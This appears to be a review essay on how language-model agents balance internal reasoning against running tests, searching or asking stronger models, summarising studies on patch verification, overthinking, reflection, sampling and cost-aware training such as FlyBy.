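Several research groups have tested whether a model can predict if a patch will pass its tests. The model may read the patch, the tests and the rest of the project but may not run them, so, as in the study by Lin and colleagues, it has outside information but no test results. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off between running tests and judging a patch without running code. Running tests reflects how the project behaves, but it can require separate setup for each patch and may not distinguish well between candidates. Judging without running code takes fewer resources but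 can be less reliable, and a patch's style may sway the judge.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether two patches for the same bug would produce the same test results. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, it was right 78.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 88.8% of the time when it had to fill in a template with what each patch changed and what would happen in each test. With the template, the model took about 2.8 times as many steps.

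In one pair, both patches were meant to shorten a year to two digits, and one called a function named "format". With the ordinary prompt, the model assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it searched the project and found that the file defined its own "format", which expects a date and would crash when given a number. Thinking further about the patch alone could not have settled the question, because the answer was in a line of the project the model had not read.

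Ugare and Chandra also tested the model on 200 patches written by another agent, half of them correct. The model could compare each patch with one known to be correct, and it was 93.0% accurate with the template. It was 86.0% accurate when it gave a single answer without exploring the project, and a simple measure of text similarity was 73% accurate. An agent fixing a new bug has no correct patch to compare with, so 93% is optimistic for that case. When the model was wrong, it had often stopped tracing the code too early, guessed what a library function did from its name, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it.

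He and colleagues removed the correct patch and used projects newer than the models, so the models could not have memorized the fixes. They measured how well each model identified the 64 bad patches in a set of 128. The score, F1, combines the share of bad patches that the model rejected with the share of its rejections that were right. GLM-5, a Chinese open model, scored 0.256, which means it caught fewer than 30% of the bad patches. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.032 and accepted nearly all of the bad patches.

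A separate program that tracked the evidence raised these scores to 0.543 and 0.496. It recorded each of the model's findings and counted a finding as sourced only if the file and line it cited existed. It also rejected any verdict that contradicted the record or left a required question open. The program could not check whether the model had understood the cited line. The improvement is large, but both scores are still below the 0.667 that a rule rejecting every patch would get on this set.

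*CWM* compares ways of choosing among patches for SWE-bench Verified. The model fixed 53.9% of the bugs with a single attempt, and 58.4% when it generated several patches and the most common one was submitted. Choosing among 16 patches by running the project's existing tests and new ones written by the model raised this to 65.8%. This third method used more compute, because the model made 40 attempts at writing tests for each bug. The agents could also run code while writing the patches, so the voting method avoided execution only when choosing among them. The tests identified many good patches that voting missed, but they also missed many, since an oracle choosing among 40 patches would have fixed 80.4% of the bugs.

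### Agents that plan instead of looking

Cuadron and colleagues examined about 4,000 records of agents working on SWE-bench Verified, covering 19 models. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score each record from 0 to 10 for what they call overthinking, a preference for internal reasoning over information from the environment. An agent scored high if it kept planning without acting, issued several dependent commands without waiting for the results, or gave up because it predicted failure. Claude scored the records without information on whether the agent had fixed the bug.

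Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. For each additional point on the score, the share of bugs fixed was about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others. This is a correlation across models, and a model's weakness could cause both the overthinking and the failures. Smaller models did tend to have higher scores. The score also counts giving up early, which almost guarantees failure however much the agent has reasoned.

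However, o1 used the environment better when it reasoned more. At high reasoning effort, it fixed 29.1% of the bugs and had an average overthinking score of 2.43, compared with 21.0% and 2.77 at low effort. Changing how it called tools made a larger difference. When o1 could use a built-in format for tool calls instead of writing commands as text, it fixed 47.7% of the bugs at high effort, and its score fell to 1.05. Some of what looked like a preference for thinking may have been difficulty with the format.

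The score was still useful for choosing between attempts by the same model. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower score. This fixed 27.3% of the bugs for $800, nearly as many as one attempt at high effort, which cost $1,400. The $800 excludes the cost of having another model read the attempts. The result suggests that a record of an agent's behaviour contains signs of whether the agent succeeded, but not that less thinking would have made it succeed.

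### More steps or longer thought

To test whether looking more helps an agent, researchers have to vary how much it looks and keep everything else the same. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, on 62 tasks from WebArena, which uses copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The agent completed 23.8% of the tasks when it reasoned briefly before each action.

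The researchers then used extra tokens in three ways. In the first, whenever the agent announced that it had finished, they asked it to reconsider and let it continue using the website. In the second, they made it think again up to four times before each action. In the third, it proposed three, five or seven actions at each step and took the most common one. The first method raised the success rate to at least 28%. With similar amounts of compute, the other two raised it by less than three percentage points.

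This comparison is stronger evidence than the logged runs because it kept the model and tasks the same. The difference is small, since four points on 62 tasks is two or three tasks. The successful method also combined two changes, a prompt to reflect and the chance to act on the result. In one case, reflection identified that the agent had displayed an address instead of changing it, and the agent went back and clicked the right button. In another, the agent accepted a driving time of 30 minutes as plausible without looking anything up. Prompting the agent to reflect too many times could also lead it to replace right answers with wrong ones.

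Later work supports the narrower conclusion that an agent benefits from checking an outcome when the result is likely to change what it does. Strong coding agents fixed almost as many bugs when Lin and colleagues prohibited them from running code. In another experiment by He and colleagues, two GLM-5 agents tried to trigger suspected faults in Java programs. Both could run code, but one also had to record its evidence in the way described above. The agent that recorded its evidence triggered 293 of 475 suspected faults of one kind and 62 of 117 of another, while the agent with an ordinary command line triggered 253 and 58. In the cases where the researchers measured efficiency, the agent that recorded its evidence ran code 35% less often and cost 59% less. Better records apparently helped it choose which runs to make.

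### Accuracy and tokens on search and arithmetic

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compares five strategies on three benchmarks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model in every case. The agent could search Wikipedia on HotPotQA, which has questions that require several facts, and on FEVER, which involves judging whether a claim is true. It had only a calculator on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The token counts include everything the model read, so repeating the searches on each new attempt at a factual question adds to them.

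| Strategy | HotPotQA | Tokens | FEVER | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.3% | 9,162 | 62.2% | 3,508 | 75.7% | 3,720 |
| One attempt, answer revised without new tool calls | 39.2% | 12,399 | 63.7% | 5,996 | 85.9% | 4,752 |
| Three attempts, vote | 44.4% | 27,846 | 63.3% | 10,752 | 79.2% | 11,434 |
| Three attempts, model combines them | 42.8% | 35,398 | 66.7% | 15,037 | 87.7% | 13,945 |
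| Reflexion, up to seven attempts with an oracle | 46.0% | 46,567 | 78.4% | 18,715 | 84.7% | 5,676 |

The second row comes closest to testing reflection alone. Rereading the record and revising the answer gained 10.2 points in arithmetic but only 0.9 and 1.5 on the factual questions. Simhadri reports that the mistakes in GSM8K were mostly calculation errors, which a careful second reading can find. But rereading cannot supply information missing from the record. On HotPotQA, the agent often repeated searches without finding the facts or invented facts that were not in the results, and on FEVER it often stopped before it had enough evidence.

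The gain in arithmetic may be larger than usual. A single attempt solved only 75.7% of the problems, while Command R7B, a much smaller model, solved 88.0% of GSM8K in tests by Silver and colleagues. The format of the agent's steps may have caused errors that a revision could easily fix.

Reflexion's results depend on an oracle that stopped it as soon as the answer was right. FEVER has only three possible answers, so retrying until the oracle accepts one is a large advantage. Simhadri warns that Reflexion would be less accurate and cost more in practice. Simhadri also concludes that sampling is inefficient when each attempt involves searching, but the table supports this less clearly than the text implies. On HotPotQA, voting came within two points of Reflexion with 40% fewer tokens and no oracle.

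### Teaching an agent when to look

Agents given a fixed instruction to check more often waste effort on easy steps, so researchers have tried to train agents to decide when to check. Shen and colleagues rewarded Gemma for completing web tasks and varied the maximum number of steps it could take. They tested the trained agents on all of WebArena and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites.

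| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The agent explored aimlessly when the limit was 30 from the start. When the limit rose during training instead, it first learned to finish simple tasks and later to go back or start a new search when it was stuck. It also wrote fewer tokens before each action, so it had learned to replace some of its thinking with looking. Sometimes it thought too little. In one task that required a project created in 2022, it noted that the project it had found dated from 2021 and submitted it anyway.

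Lee and colleagues gave their agent a direct reason to economize. Their system, FlyBy, trains a small model to reason first and then decide whether to send a question to one of three stronger models, with longer answers and higher prices at each level. The stronger models never receive the original problem, and the system rejects a question that copies too much of it, so the small model has to identify what it is missing.

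Training started from Qwen3-4B and had two stages. Lee and colleagues first collected failed attempts that a single question could turn into successes, and trained the model to imitate the repaired versions, along with ordinary reasoning traces. This taught it how to ask. They then used 80 steps of reinforcement learning to teach it when asking was worth the price. The reward for an attempt was

r = 1 − λĈ if the answer was right, and 0 if it was wrong

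where Ĉ is the cost of the attempt relative to others on the same problem and λ sets how much cost matters. The cost includes both the small model's own computation and the price of its questions. If λ were 0.3, a right answer with a relative cost of 0.2 would earn 0.94, and one with a cost of 1 would earn 0.7. Charging for failures as well would have made a cheap failure better than an expensive one, and the model might have learned to give up quickly on hard problems. The disadvantage is that the reward gives the model no reason to save money on an attempt that is going to fail.

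Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,158 problems in mathematics, science, medicine and general reasoning. They chose problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at most a quarter of its attempts.

| System | pass@8 | Cost of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2% | 1.06 cents |
| Same model, told about the tool but not trained | 24.4% | 0.67 cents |
| One question to a stronger model before reasoning | 34.1% | 0.86 cents |
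| FlyBy-4B, first stage only | 36.4% | 0.72 cents |
| FlyBy-4B | 46.0% | 0.74 cents |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 2.04 cents |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model it could ask | 56.9% | 5.01 cents |

FlyBy-4B more than doubled the original model's pass@8. It also cost less to run, because a short answer from outside could replace a long stretch of reasoning. Access to the tool alone explains little of the gain, since the untrained model improved by only three points with it. Asking once at the start was much less effective than asking after some reasoning, especially on harder problems.

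Some problems are in the set only because Qwen3-4B failed them by chance, which puts it at a disadvantage. This effect is probably small, since another version of the same model, which Lee and colleagues trained to reason better without asking questions, scored 21.6%. Pass@8 also assumes an oracle that can pick out a correct answer from eight attempts. A single attempt by FlyBy-4B was right only 16.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for Qwen3-8B.

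FlyBy's answers come from the weights of other models, not from observing the world. Those models could predict whether a patch would pass its tests, with the error rates described above, but they could not run the tests. However, the reward does not depend on where an answer comes from, so Lee and colleagues' method could also teach an agent when to run a test or take a measurement.
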